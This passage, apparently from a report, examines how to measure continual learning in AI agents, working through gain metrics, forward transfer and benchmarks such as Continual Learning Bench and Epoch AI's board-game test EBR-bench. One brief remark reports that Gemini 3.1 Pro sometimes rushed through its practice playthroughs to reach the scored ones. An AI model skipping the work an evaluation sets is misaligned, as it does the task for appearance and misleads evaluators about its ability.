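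The maximum can be misleading too. In their poker task, the maximum comes from simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand. A newcomer has to play some hands to discover that strategy, so even an excellent learner would fall short of 100%. A normalised gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean the system learned a quarter of what it could have.

Gain can also come from failures in the fresh-start run. Asawa and colleagues found this in a task where agents answer questions about an unfamiliar database using at most 15 queries. A correct answer scores higher if the agent uses fewer queries, and a wrong or over-budget answer scores zero. Fresh-start scores often dropped to zero while the experienced agent's scores stayed modest, so the gain came more from those zeros than from any steady improvement.

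For example, an agent with experience might score 0.50 on each of ten tasks, but from a fresh start score 0.50 on six of them and zero on four, an average of 0.30. Its normalised gain would be 28.6%, the same as for a system that improved from 0.30 to 0.50 on every task. Experience may have prevented the four failures, perhaps because the agent already knew which table to search. But the fresh-start run might also have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a time limit. To find out, the evaluator would have to read the records of the failed attempts and repeat the fresh-start run, which Asawa and colleagues ran only once for each task and system.

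Ranking systems by gain can put the worst performer first if its fresh-start score is poor enough. In the benchmark's medical task, where agents estimate patients' survival from a series of studies, one of the twelve systems had both the lowest total score, −0.78, and the largest gain, 0.80. Its fresh-start total was about −1.58. Experience seemed to help it, but mostly by making very bad estimates less bad.

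### Stability and plasticity

A single gain figure also hides when the learning helped. Some streams in the benchmark consist of several stretches with different conditions, such as a run of poker hands against a cautious opponent followed by a run against an aggressive one. On the first task of a new stretch, an agent has only its older experience to rely on. On the later tasks it also has feedback from the new conditions. Asawa and colleagues use this to split normalised gain into two parts:

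stability = share of tasks that open a stretch × average gain on those tasks / headroom

plasticity = share of all other tasks × average gain on those tasks / headroom

Headroom is the average for the whole stream, so the two parts add up to the normalised gain. Suppose a stream has four stretches of five tasks, the maximum is 1, and the fresh-start score is always 0.30. With experience, the agent averages 0.34 on the first task of each stretch and 0.54 on the other sixteen tasks. Stability is 0.2 × 0.04 / 0.70, or 1.1%. Plasticity is 0.8 × 0.24 / 0.70, or 27.4%. The total is again 28.6%, and the split shows that the agent adapted well to each new stretch but got little help from earlier ones.

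There are usually far fewer opening tasks than later ones, so the sizes of the two parts are not directly comparable. Even if the agent had gained the same 0.20 from experience on every task, stability would be 5.7% and plasticity 22.9%. Dividing each part by its share of the tasks corrects for this.

Stability is also measured from very little data. The poker task has 120 hands in five stretches, and only one hand from each stretch counts towards stability. The first of these comes before the agent has any experience, so only four hands per run can show whether older lessons helped. Averaging many runs would make the estimate steadier.

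Stability here means using old experience when conditions change, which is closer to forward transfer than to the term's meaning in earlier research, keeping up performance on old tasks. The poker stream does bring back two earlier opponents, and the hands just after their return test more directly whether the agent remembers them.

### Speed of learning

Two systems can reach the same level at very different speeds. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe several ways to compare learning curves, which plot a score against the number of attempts. In this invented example, a system makes five attempts at a new task, once with experience of earlier tasks and once without:

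| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier experience | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Without it | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 56 |

The jumpstart, the difference on the first attempt, is 20 points. It measures how much the earlier experience helps at the start, but not learning on the new task. The difference in final performance is zero, so a test of final performance alone would show no benefit. Final scores are also difficult to use in practice, because it is hard to know when a system has stopped improving.

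Time to threshold is the number of attempts a system needs to reach a chosen score. If the threshold is 80, the system here reaches it on its third attempt with earlier experience and on its fourth without. The measure is easy to understand and useful to anyone who needs a particular standard of work. But the choice of threshold can determine which system appears to learn faster. Another system that scored 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 would reach 50 before either version of this one but would never reach 80. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) instead counts the experiences a system needs before its score levels off, which removes the arbitrary threshold but again requires a way to recognise a plateau.

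The area between the curves takes every attempt into account. Wołczyk and colleagues convert it to a share of the available headroom, using scores from 0 to 1:

forward transfer = (average with earlier experience − average without it) / (1 − average without it)

For the table above, this is (0.68 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 27%. The formula has the same form as normalised gain and is also undefined if the comparison system has a perfect score throughout, so tasks that were too easy were left out. The result also depends on the length of the test. If both versions continued to score 80 for five more attempts, forward transfer would fall to 19%, even though the learning had not changed.

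Taylor and Stone also describe a ratio that divides the difference by the average without experience, which here gives 21%. An extra weakness of this ratio is that it would drop to 16% if the scoring rule gave everybody 20 more points. The headroom formula would give the same result as long as the maximum also rose by 20.

All these comparisons depend on what the system without earlier experience can do. In Continual World, that system starts with an untrained network but practises the new task for a million steps, as long as the system trained on earlier tasks, so the comparison shows whether the earlier tasks make learning faster. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar games, the comparison agent loses its experience after every episode, so it cannot improve from one episode to the next. A gap between the two agents' learning curves shows that experience helps, but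 it could come entirely from practice at the same game.

Wołczyk and colleagues also estimated how much transfer a good method should achieve. They trained networks on pairs of tasks and measured how much learning the first task helped with the second. For each task in their 20-task sequence, they then took the highest transfer from any available first task. These values averaged 0.46. A system could exceed this average by combining lessons from several tasks, but 0.46 is a more realistic target than a perfect score. The methods they tested often prevented forgetting but reduced forward transfer.

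Papers use the term "forward transfer" for several quantities, so their figures are comparable only if the formulas match. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure performance before any practice on the new task, while the robot-arm formula measures performance during practice. According to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the second meaning is the usual one in continual reinforcement learning. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a third, the change in a task's score from the end of one training stage to the end of the next. *ACCRUE* uses the term for average success while learning new tasks, with no baseline subtracted, so a system could score high without any transfer.

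When a system does useful work as it learns, its average performance over time may matter more than its final score. In one part of *AHABENCH*, agents run a simulated vending business for a year. One model ended with a profit of $495, but its running total averaged −$10 over the year because it recovered from its losses late. Cheng and colleagues report both figures, along with the largest fall from an earlier peak, which matters to an owner with limited cash.

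Taylor and Stone distinguish between counting only the time spent on the new task and counting the time spent on earlier tasks too. Suppose an agent needs 10 hours to learn a job after 100 hours of other work, and 30 hours without it. If the other work was worth doing anyway, the experience saved 20 hours. If its only purpose was to prepare the agent, the agent spent 80 hours more than it would have by learning the job directly.

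## Series of related tasks with a hidden common structure

Working through earlier tasks can give a system an advantage over a fresh start only if those tasks contain something that helps with later ones. Most collections of test questions don't, so researchers who want to measure learning have had to write new series of tasks with a hidden structure, meaning unstated regularities that the tasks share and that a system can discover only through experience.

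### Three conditions for a task stream

Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for the streams in Continual Learning Bench: headroom, shared hidden structure and useful feedback.

Headroom means that a system's first scores are well below the maximum and that only experience of this stream can close the gap. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because a system could score low on a set of unsolved mathematics problems and, after failing at ten of them, be no better prepared for the eleventh.

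The hidden structure could be the layout of a company's code or the habits of an opponent at cards. It has to recur throughout the series, be absent from the instructions, and be specific to that series. Skill at writing database queries would not qualify, because a better-trained model would already have it on the first task.

Feedback is evidence from early episodes that a system can use in later ones, such as an error message, a failed test or a score. Without it, even a perfect learner could not learn anything from the early episodes.

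Joining existing benchmark items into a series usually fails all three conditions, as Asawa's example of competition mathematics shows. A strong enough model can solve the problems with what it learned in training, so the room for improvement doesn't depend on experience with earlier problems. The problems also differ from one another, so little of what the model learns on one applies to the next. Finally, the feedback is about a problem that won't appear again.

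Earlier benchmarks met some of the conditions. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* describes LifelongAgentBench (Zheng et al., 2025) as a test of whether agents accumulate knowledge over interdependent tasks. The tasks share some structure because the benchmark's designers built them around a list of named skills, such as particular database and command-line operations. Asawa and colleagues object that these skills are general. A model with better training in databases would score higher from the first task onwards without learning anything during the test. SWE-Bench-CL, also from 2025, has a more specific structure because it puts programming issues from the same repository in sequence. But it only measures whether the agent solved each issue, and Asawa and colleagues consider that score saturated, with no room left for improvement.

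Old benchmark items can be reused if they share a structure and a new scoring method leaves room for improvement. Asawa and colleagues say their conditions rule out streams made from existing benchmarks, yet one of their own streams consists of 19 issues from SWE-bench. They took nine from one small Python project and ten from another, choosing issues close enough in time to concern much the same code. They also changed the scoring so that a solved issue earns more if the agent needed fewer of its 40 steps, and an unsolved one earns nothing. A model that can already fix every issue can therefore still improve by finding the right file sooner. The remaining weakness is that both projects are public, so a model may know their layout from its training.

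### A database that changes halfway

The database stream meets the conditions more fully. An agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews, with 50,000 products from each of three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. A domain expert wrote the questions by hand. The agent gets no description of the ten tables but can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question.

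The researchers altered the data so that a model couldn't guess the layout from general knowledge. They disguised the column names, for example by changing "price" to "prc". Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two categories are in dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments has no table of product types. The data also includes decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

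Suppose a question asks how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. An agent needs to know that the electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", and that a column called "vrf" contains a 1 for each verified purchase. If it learned this from earlier questions, one query is enough. Asawa and colleagues estimate that an agent without that knowledge would need two or three. A correct answer scores

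score = 1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

so one query gives 0.93 and three give 0.80, while a failed answer gives zero.

After question 20, the researchers change the database, as a company might when it moves to a new system. This is drift, a change in the environment that makes some earlier lessons false. They make four main changes:

- Electronics gets a second price column with updated prices, but the old column stays.
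- Office products gets a new column for verified purchases, which is filled in for only 70% of the reviews.
- Review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old dates disappear.
- A new table of attributes for musical instruments replaces the old one, which loses some of its rows and gets "_legacy" added to its name.

An agent that looks for the attributes table under its old name gets an error, so it knows immediately that something has changed. The old electronics prices are more dangerous because a query on them still runs and returns a plausible figure. The agent can only suspect a problem once it learns that its answer was wrong. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and trust the new column for verified purchases just because it is new, in which case it will miss 30% of the reviews. Many of the older lessons still hold, so an agent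 that discards everything would lose useful knowledge.

Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept an early false belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The best system on this stream, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.55 with experience and about 0.2 from a fresh start. That gap is far too large to be explained by making a couple fewer queries per question.

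Some streams appear to drift although their underlying structure is fixed. In one, an agent receives 90 scans of a radio band and reports after each scan which frequencies are in use, including those whose transmitters are currently silent. The full set of 13 channels never changes, but five wide ones dominate the first 30 scans, four narrow ones begin to appear in the next 30, and the rest become active only in the last 30. What the agent learns early stays true, but it will do badly if it assumes it has already seen every channel.

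### Results in six domains

The other streams cover code repair, poker, sales forecasting and medical statistics. Two of the researchers reviewed each stream, and two or three specialists in the field then judged whether it was realistic, whether its early steps contained reusable lessons, and whether performance could measurably improve. Each specialist spent about two hours per review round.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems that combined five models with several ways of retaining experience from earlier tasks. They ran 11 of the systems five times on each stream, and shuffled the tasks within each stretch where the design allowed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window had the highest average normalised gain, at 25.4% (± 3.6 points).

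That average hides large differences. The published totals allow a calculation for each stream:

| Stream | Episodes | Fresh start | With experience | Maximum | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 12 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database | 40 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio band | 90 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Code repair | 19 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Patient survival | 20 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 7% |
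| Poker | 120 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Nearly half of the leading result comes from furniture sales, the shortest stream. Without it, the average would be about 16%.

The sales stream concerns an invented retailer with shops in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Each year the agent sees the past year's sales for one shop and has to forecast demand in all three, including for products that do not appear in the data. The retailer's system deletes older records, but an experienced agent can keep its own copies, along with its programs. A fresh-start agent has to estimate growth from one year of sales in one city. Much of the 71% may therefore come from having more data, though the experienced agent still has to work out growth rates from that data.

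The radio stream also rewards good record-keeping, as do the database and code streams to a large extent. In each, the agent mostly learns facts it can write down, such as where a transmitter or a file is. Gains were smallest in the poker and medical streams, where the agent has to infer a pattern from noisy evidence. With only six streams, which differ in many other ways, we can't establish that this is the cause. But the results fit the earlier objection to Patel's saxophone analogy, that stored text may work well for facts even if it works poorly for skills.

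Systems also learned very little in the medical stream, Cohort Studies. The agent receives data from five studies of an invented disease and estimates survival after 12, 24 and 36 months for 36 groups of patients. Each study uses its own names for the variables, records only some of them, and recruits an unrepresentative set of patients. The agent therefore has to combine studies to estimate survival for groups it can't assess from the current study alone. Seven of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it, although several of these losses were well within the margin of error. Asawa and colleagues think coincidental patterns in the data misled the agents.

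The design may be partly responsible, because the agent gets no score after any of its 20 reports and can judge its estimates only by comparing studies with one another. This is a weak form of the feedback the third condition requires. The specialists believed the structure was learnable, but no system has learned it, and a human analyst's results would be better evidence of whether it is learnable than the specialists' opinion. Asawa and colleagues' project page mentions work on human baselines for some of the streams.

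### Full history and dedicated memory systems

The leading system uses the simplest method. Its harness keeps the whole record of earlier episodes in the context and cuts it only if the window overflows. Asawa and colleagues compared this with methods that select or rewrite what the agent keeps. In the notepad method, the model keeps its own notes and sees them at each step. Mem0 extracts separate memories and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each episode. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, holds one long conversation and compacts it as it grows.

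All five methods ran with the same model, GPT-5.4, which makes their results comparable:

| Method | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | $18.30 |
| Codex (one run) | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | $14.30 |

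Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context outperforms dedicated memory systems, partly because those systems store false generalisations and outdated beliefs. This conclusion is too strong for Mem0, which gained as much as full history at the same cost. Mem0's average reward was lower, but the margins of error overlap. The evidence against ACE is much stronger, since it cost over three times as much as full history and gained less than half as much. A safer conclusion is that none of the memory systems clearly beat full history.

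This may depend on the length of the streams, which have between 12 and 120 episodes. In a talk about the benchmark, Asawa called them "medium-horizon" and said they may not have been long enough to expose the limits of using the full history. Over a year of work, the full record would no longer fit, so the system would have to select from it.

### What a strong model can score without learning

Any test of learning has to consider whether a stronger model would score higher without learning anything. In Continual Learning Bench, it would usually get a higher reward, most clearly in poker. With no memory of earlier hands, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds over the 120 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Ten of the 12 systems won less than that even when they could draw on earlier hands, so a ranking by total winnings would place the Sonnet 4.6 without memory above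 them.

Gain removes most of this advantage, because a model that learns nothing has a gain of about zero however well it plays. Gain also shows when a model's own notes make it play worse. Sonnet 4.6's winnings fell by about two-thirds, from 317 big blinds to 115, when it played with the notepad. Total winnings alone would have made it look like an average player and hidden the harm from its notes.

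The radio stream avoids this problem by design. A model can't report a silent transmitter it has never seen, however much it knows about radio, so all 12 systems had almost exactly the same fresh-start score, 0.22. Any difference in reward therefore comes from how the systems use experience. After 90 scans, the averages ranged from 0.22 for ACE to 0.51 for GPT-5.4 with full history. Few real jobs can be reduced to a task like this, but it is a good example to follow when designing a stream.

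More capable models did not always gain more. With full history, Google's small Gemini 3 Flash had a normalised gain of 16.4%, compared with 6.2% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7, which cost more to run than Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5%. So gain measures something other than general ability, though five models are too few to establish how the two are related.

All of these models are now out of date. The newest, Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026. In late November, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues publish with the company Snorkel AI still listed the same 12 systems, although its website ranked GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other benchmarks. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, lists dozens of capability tests but not Continual Learning Bench. The 25.4% is therefore a result for models from early 2026 and does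 not show the limit of current ones.

The leaderboard's averages also differ from those in the paper. Sonnet 4.6 with full history still has the highest reward, 19.6%, but its gain is 24.1%, level with Claude Code's. Opus 4.7's reward is 18.3%, up from 10.2% in the paper. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 now has a larger gain than full history, 22.4% against 18.9%. The radio stream scores match the paper's, so the changes must come from other streams or from how the averages are calculated. Small differences in rank between these systems therefore mean little.

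### Streams built for reuse

Continual Learning Bench includes only streams that its designers believe teach something, so it can't show what happens to the same memory system when there is nothing to learn. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing two kinds of stream. In "compositional" streams, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an early programming task might ask for a function that reads dates, and a later one might need that function to sort a list of events. Naive streams aren't guaranteed to allow such reuse. The tasks cover programming, research with many documents, and language reasoning.

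The naive streams did little to separate good memory designs from bad ones, while the compositional streams showed clearer differences in how well the designs absorbed new material. So if a study using naive streams finds that memory doesn't help, the memory may be poor, or the tasks may have contained nothing useful to remember.

Naive streams are still useful as a control. Shu and colleagues found that memory sometimes made performance worse on them and on separate tasks outside the stream. An agent in ordinary use will encounter many unrelated tasks, so a memory system should at least not make it worse at them.

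Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists top accuracies of 66.7% on the compositional stream and 44.5% on the naive one for Shu and colleagues' programming tasks. The 22-point gap does not measure a gain from learning, because it compares different streams, and the tasks in one may be easier. A stronger model would probably score higher on both even without learning. On a separate set of programming tasks, the best accuracy was 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one, so whatever agents learned from the compositional stream seems to have helped little on other programming tasks.

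*LifeMem* avoids the problem of unequal tasks by presenting the same kind of material in two orders. With GPT-4o mini, the same memory system scored 44.1 when similar tasks came together and 39.6 when the order was random. With DeepSeek V3.2, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3. General ability can't explain either difference because the model stays the same. When the system held randomly ordered tasks and added them to memory in groups of five related tasks, it recovered between 45% and 65% of the loss. A shared structure is apparently easier to exploit when related tasks are close together, so a designer can make the same system look like a better or worse learner by reordering the tasks.

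### Ladders of professional tasks

A program can score the streams above. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses work closer to an office job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task consists of five assignments within one job, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next.

Later assignments draw on what the agent learned or produced earlier, such as data from a previous level, a way of using a tool, a user's preferences, or a rule of the profession. The files and the 19 simulated applications keep the effects of earlier actions. The agent's notes and stored skills also carry over from one ladder to the next, while the model's weights stay fixed. A second AI agent grades the work against 16,125 criteria that people wrote in advance.

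Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 performed best of the 17 combinations of harness and model. It passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. For these results, an agent that failed a level received feedback and could submit once more. This raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points over a single submission without feedback.

The main score is weak evidence of whether a system learns. Suppose that a system learns nothing and has a 76% chance of passing any level it reaches. It would pass the first level in 76% of tasks, the first two in 58%, and all five in 25%. Averaged over the ladder, it would clear 47% of the levels. These numbers are very close to Opus 5's results. This doesn't prove that Opus 5 learned nothing, since the same results could occur if later levels were harder and experience made up for the difference.

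A stronger model that learns nothing would also do much better. With an 85% chance of passing each level, it would clear 63% of the levels and finish 44% of the tasks. Because a model that fails one level can't attempt the later ones, a modest difference in ability produces a large difference in the score.

The 5.3 points are closer to a measure of learning, because the model is the same in both settings. But they combine the effects of feedback and a second attempt, and an agent that passes one more level also gets a chance at the next. Allowing a second submission without feedback would separate the effect of feedback from that of the second attempt. To measure what an agent learns from the earlier levels, an evaluator could start one agent at the fourth level with the necessary files but no earlier experience, then compare it with an agent that had passed the earlier levels. *Continual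 Learning Exam* allows tests to begin at any level, so its material would support this comparison.

Two other benchmarks also move from easier to harder tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains, each with a sequence of 100 linked subtasks. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but how much varied a lot between models and domains.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests agents that act in a physical environment, giving them two basic tasks before each advanced one. It treats success on the advanced task as a direct measure of continual learning, which is a mistake because a capable agent might succeed without practice. The benchmark also has agents attempt the advanced tasks without doing the basic ones first. The difference between the two success rates is the right measure, since it is the part that practice can explain.

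### The same test after different experience

Cheng and colleagues' AHABENCH keeps the final test the same and varies only what the agent did before it. In the mystery puzzles described earlier, the agent can ask up to 20 questions. It earns up to 70 points for explaining the story correctly and up to 30 for asking few questions. The researchers test seven stories in four languages, three times each, which gives up to 84 pairs of hint-free attempts per model. In each pair, one attempt follows the six earlier mysteries and the other is made without them.

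| Model | Without earlier mysteries | After six mysteries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6 | 44.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | 12.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 |

Only Qwen's gain was clearly above zero, with a 95% interval from 7.4 to 20.0 points. Kimi's loss is especially uncertain because only 37 of its pairs produced a usable result. Ranking by final score would again reward a strong model that learned nothing, because Gemini scored 41.6 without seeing any earlier mystery, which is more than Qwen scored after seeing six.

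The mysteries have unrelated solutions, so only a way of asking questions should carry over between them. An earlier story might teach the agent to check early whether a prominent object is what it seems. By the standards of Continual Learning Bench, this hidden structure is weak, because a model could have learned the same habit in training. A model that already asks good questions has less to learn from the stream, which might be why Gemini gained so little. A low gain here could therefore mean either that a model learns poorly or that it already asked good questions.

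Another part of AHABENCH compares two kinds of feedback. The agent tries a computational problem, receives either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and then has to solve a new problem that requires the same computation. Qwen solved 94% of the 50 new problems after receiving the explanation and code, and 6% after the answer alone. All seven models did worse with only the answer, by between 32 and 90 percentage points.

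Both versions share the same underlying structure, but the agent has to discover it in one and is given it in the other. A high score after full teaching mostly shows that a model can adapt a program it was given. Seeing only the answer did help some models. Among the problems that GPT-5.4 answered in all three conditions, it solved 56.5% with no example, 73.9% after seeing only the answer to an example, and 95.7% after full teaching. Most of the 73.9% reflects ability that GPT-5.4 already had, and without the no-example score it would all look like learning.

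## Playing an unfamiliar game many times

The tasks in a task stream change from one episode to the next, so progress depends on how much they have in common. Playing the same game repeatedly avoids this problem because the rules and goals stay the same. A player who learns anything useful should do better in the tenth playthrough than in the first. The research organisation Epoch AI built its benchmark EBR-bench around this idea.

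### The game and the scoring

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test based on the card game of that name, in which a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes missions. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. The game also involves very little spatial reasoning, so a model that is poor at interpreting images can still do well. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play through the part used in the benchmark, and mastering the game can take dozens.

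Each playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. A player can complete up to 21 objectives, which include missions, rewards and some notable events. The agent gets the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but no list of the objectives. It has to play to find out what counts as an objective and how to achieve it.

A run consists of ten playthroughs. The first eight are for learning, and the agent's score is the better of the last two. Its instructions include these rules, so it can explore in the early playthroughs even if that means doing badly in them. It can keep notes in a folder, and it needs them because the harness compacts its context several times in a single playthrough. Epoch AI now repeats the run five times for each model.

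### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played the game 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human had completed. That figure came from one person's account of a recent playthrough, so it shows what is possible rather than typical. Epoch AI guessed that newcomers would complete 0 to 8 objectives on their first attempt, mostly towards the lower end, and that the models started out better than many of them.

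GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level. Ranking the models by final score would therefore have shown a year of modest progress on a test of learning, although there was no sign that any of them had learned. The progress is also uncertain, since Epoch AI called its estimates noisy and thought GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5.

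The agents' worst mistakes involved fatigue, the game's form of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. A player who takes less fatigue has more rounds to complete objectives.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

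These figures fit a 24-card deck from which the player also draws one card per round. For the two models, 24 / (1 + 2.1) gives 7.7 rounds, about half as many as the expert gets. Experts efficiently remove the sources of fatigue before they pursue an objective, while the agents often pursued the objective first and took the damage. A lack of feedback can't explain this, because the agents could see their decks shrinking in every playthrough.

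The models also explored too little. Players build their deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might have twice the maximum score of the weakest. There are 32 basic types of deck, since players choose from four "background", four "specialty" and two "role" cards. Each model used its favourite type in 50% to 100% of its learning playthroughs. An agent can't try all 32 types in eight playthroughs, but if it always uses the same one, it can't discover that another is better. Newer models, if anything, explored less, since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up its last four chances to practise by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the scored ones.

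An agent might fail to improve because it can't work out the right lessons or because it can't apply them. To find out which, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives with the guide than in the ordinary ten-playthrough setting. Epoch AI considered this a modest gain, given that the guide was essentially an answer key.

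That judgement was partly premature, because some of the shortfall was due to the guide. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, with a specific deck and steps to follow, which raised scores by more than the earlier one. Together, the experiments suggest that the July models could use somebody else's advice better than they could produce their own, since they had gained almost nothing from their own notes over 30 playthroughs.

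### The learning score

A curve of scores within one run is hard to interpret. An agent that knows its early playthroughs don't count may sacrifice points to explore, in which case its score could rise at the end merely because it has stopped exploring. On 27 July, Epoch AI added a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which the agent has no time to practise and is under instructions to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the difference:

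learning score = better of the last two playthroughs in a long run − better of the two in a short run

The long run has 10 playthroughs or, in some experiments, 18. The learning score is only close to the gain over a fresh start, because the agent in the short run can use its notes from the first playthrough in the second. For a ten-playthrough run, the score therefore measures what eight more playthroughs add. Both runs use the better of two results, so a lucky shuffle of the cards is equally likely to help either.

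At the end of July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had learning scores between 2 and 3. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and tend to learn more.

Five objectives out of 21 is a large improvement, and it overturns the July finding that practice makes no difference. Its exact size is less certain because Epoch AI has not published the two scores behind the figure, a margin of error, or the setting used. If it tested Opus 5.5 in several settings with five runs each, the highest result would probably overstate the improvement, because which setting scores highest depends partly on chance. The gains of 2 to 3 objectives are smaller but appear in more than one model, so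 they may be a more reliable guide to what current systems learn from this game.

Epoch AI dropped the 18-playthrough runs in September because the extra playthroughs cost a lot and seemed to have little effect. Most of the models in those runs had learned little from ten playthroughs either, so the result doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would keep improving with more playthroughs.

### An overpowered card

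OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so well that Epoch AI changed the game. One card lets a player bypass much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it, but Astra built its play around it. Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts, according to a 7 October update summarised in Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the author page of one of the benchmark's designers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this "a creative way to break" the benchmark.

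Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and removed every mention of it from the agents' reference material. Epoch AI accepted that Astra's approach was legitimate and that the best human player had used it too, but wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick".

There is a good case that Astra's discovery counts as learning. Nothing in the instructions pointed to the card, and other models had played with it without discovering what it could do. The eight unscored playthroughs exist so that players can find strategies like this. An employee who found a permitted way to skip half of a tedious process would get credit for it, and nobody would say they had failed to learn the job because they never mastered the skipped half.

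One objection is that Astra may not have needed any experience to find it. The agents can look up any card before their first move, and a strong enough model might see from the text alone how powerful this one is. Astra would then have had this ability from the start. A learning score with the card allowed would help separate the two explanations. If Astra also got perfect scores in two-playthrough runs, it probably understood the card from reading about it or very soon afterwards. If it needed several playthroughs to get perfect scores, the improvement should be attributed to experience.

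Another objection is that a single discovery is weak evidence of learning in general. A player who depends on the card can score 21 out of 21 and still be bad at most of what makes the game difficult. A perfect score also leaves no room for a higher one, so the benchmark could no longer show whether Astra, or any model that found the same card, improved with practice. This is the strongest reason for the ban, and it applies whether or not the discovery was learning.

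A drawback of the ban is that the designers removed a strategy after seeing that it worked, and they might have to do so again if the next model finds another shortcut. Epoch AI checked several other leading models and found that losing the card made no significant difference to their scores. It reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without the card, but older models' published scores still come from the original game. It also plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed as a side experiment. Publishing both results would be better than publishing only the scores without the card, because the difference would show how much of a model's score comes from the shortcut.

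Models tended to repeat the same strategies rather than explore, so Epoch AI's September changes also added a setting in which one agent can direct up to four others and up to four games can run at once. The scored playthroughs stay locked until all the learning playthroughs are finished. Scores on the main leaderboard still come from a single agent.

### An outside audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the first version of EBR-bench in July 2026. The auditors found no particular flaws in the game tasks and called the benchmark "extremely well constructed". They did find a bug in the game software, which Epoch AI fixed in August.

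The auditors viewed it less favourably as a test of continual learning, concluding that it "may measure continual learning" but under-elicits it, meaning the setup prevents models from showing all they can do. An agent can carry lessons forward only in its notes and in the summaries that compaction produces. The auditors saw agents leave contradictions in their notes and record irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy.

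They suggested runs without notes or without compaction to find out what each contributes. Epoch AI replied that this would make the test impractical, because models compact several times per playthrough, and offered the learning score as an approximation. The score is only a partial substitute because the two-playthrough agent still has notes and compaction. A positive score shows that more experience helped, but not how the agent retained it.

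The auditors also wanted agents to have many more playthroughs. Epoch AI declined, citing the small effect of its 18-playthrough runs, and rejected three other suggestions:

- Make agents reorganise their notes at regular intervals. Epoch AI regards keeping notes in order as one of the abilities that the benchmark should measure.
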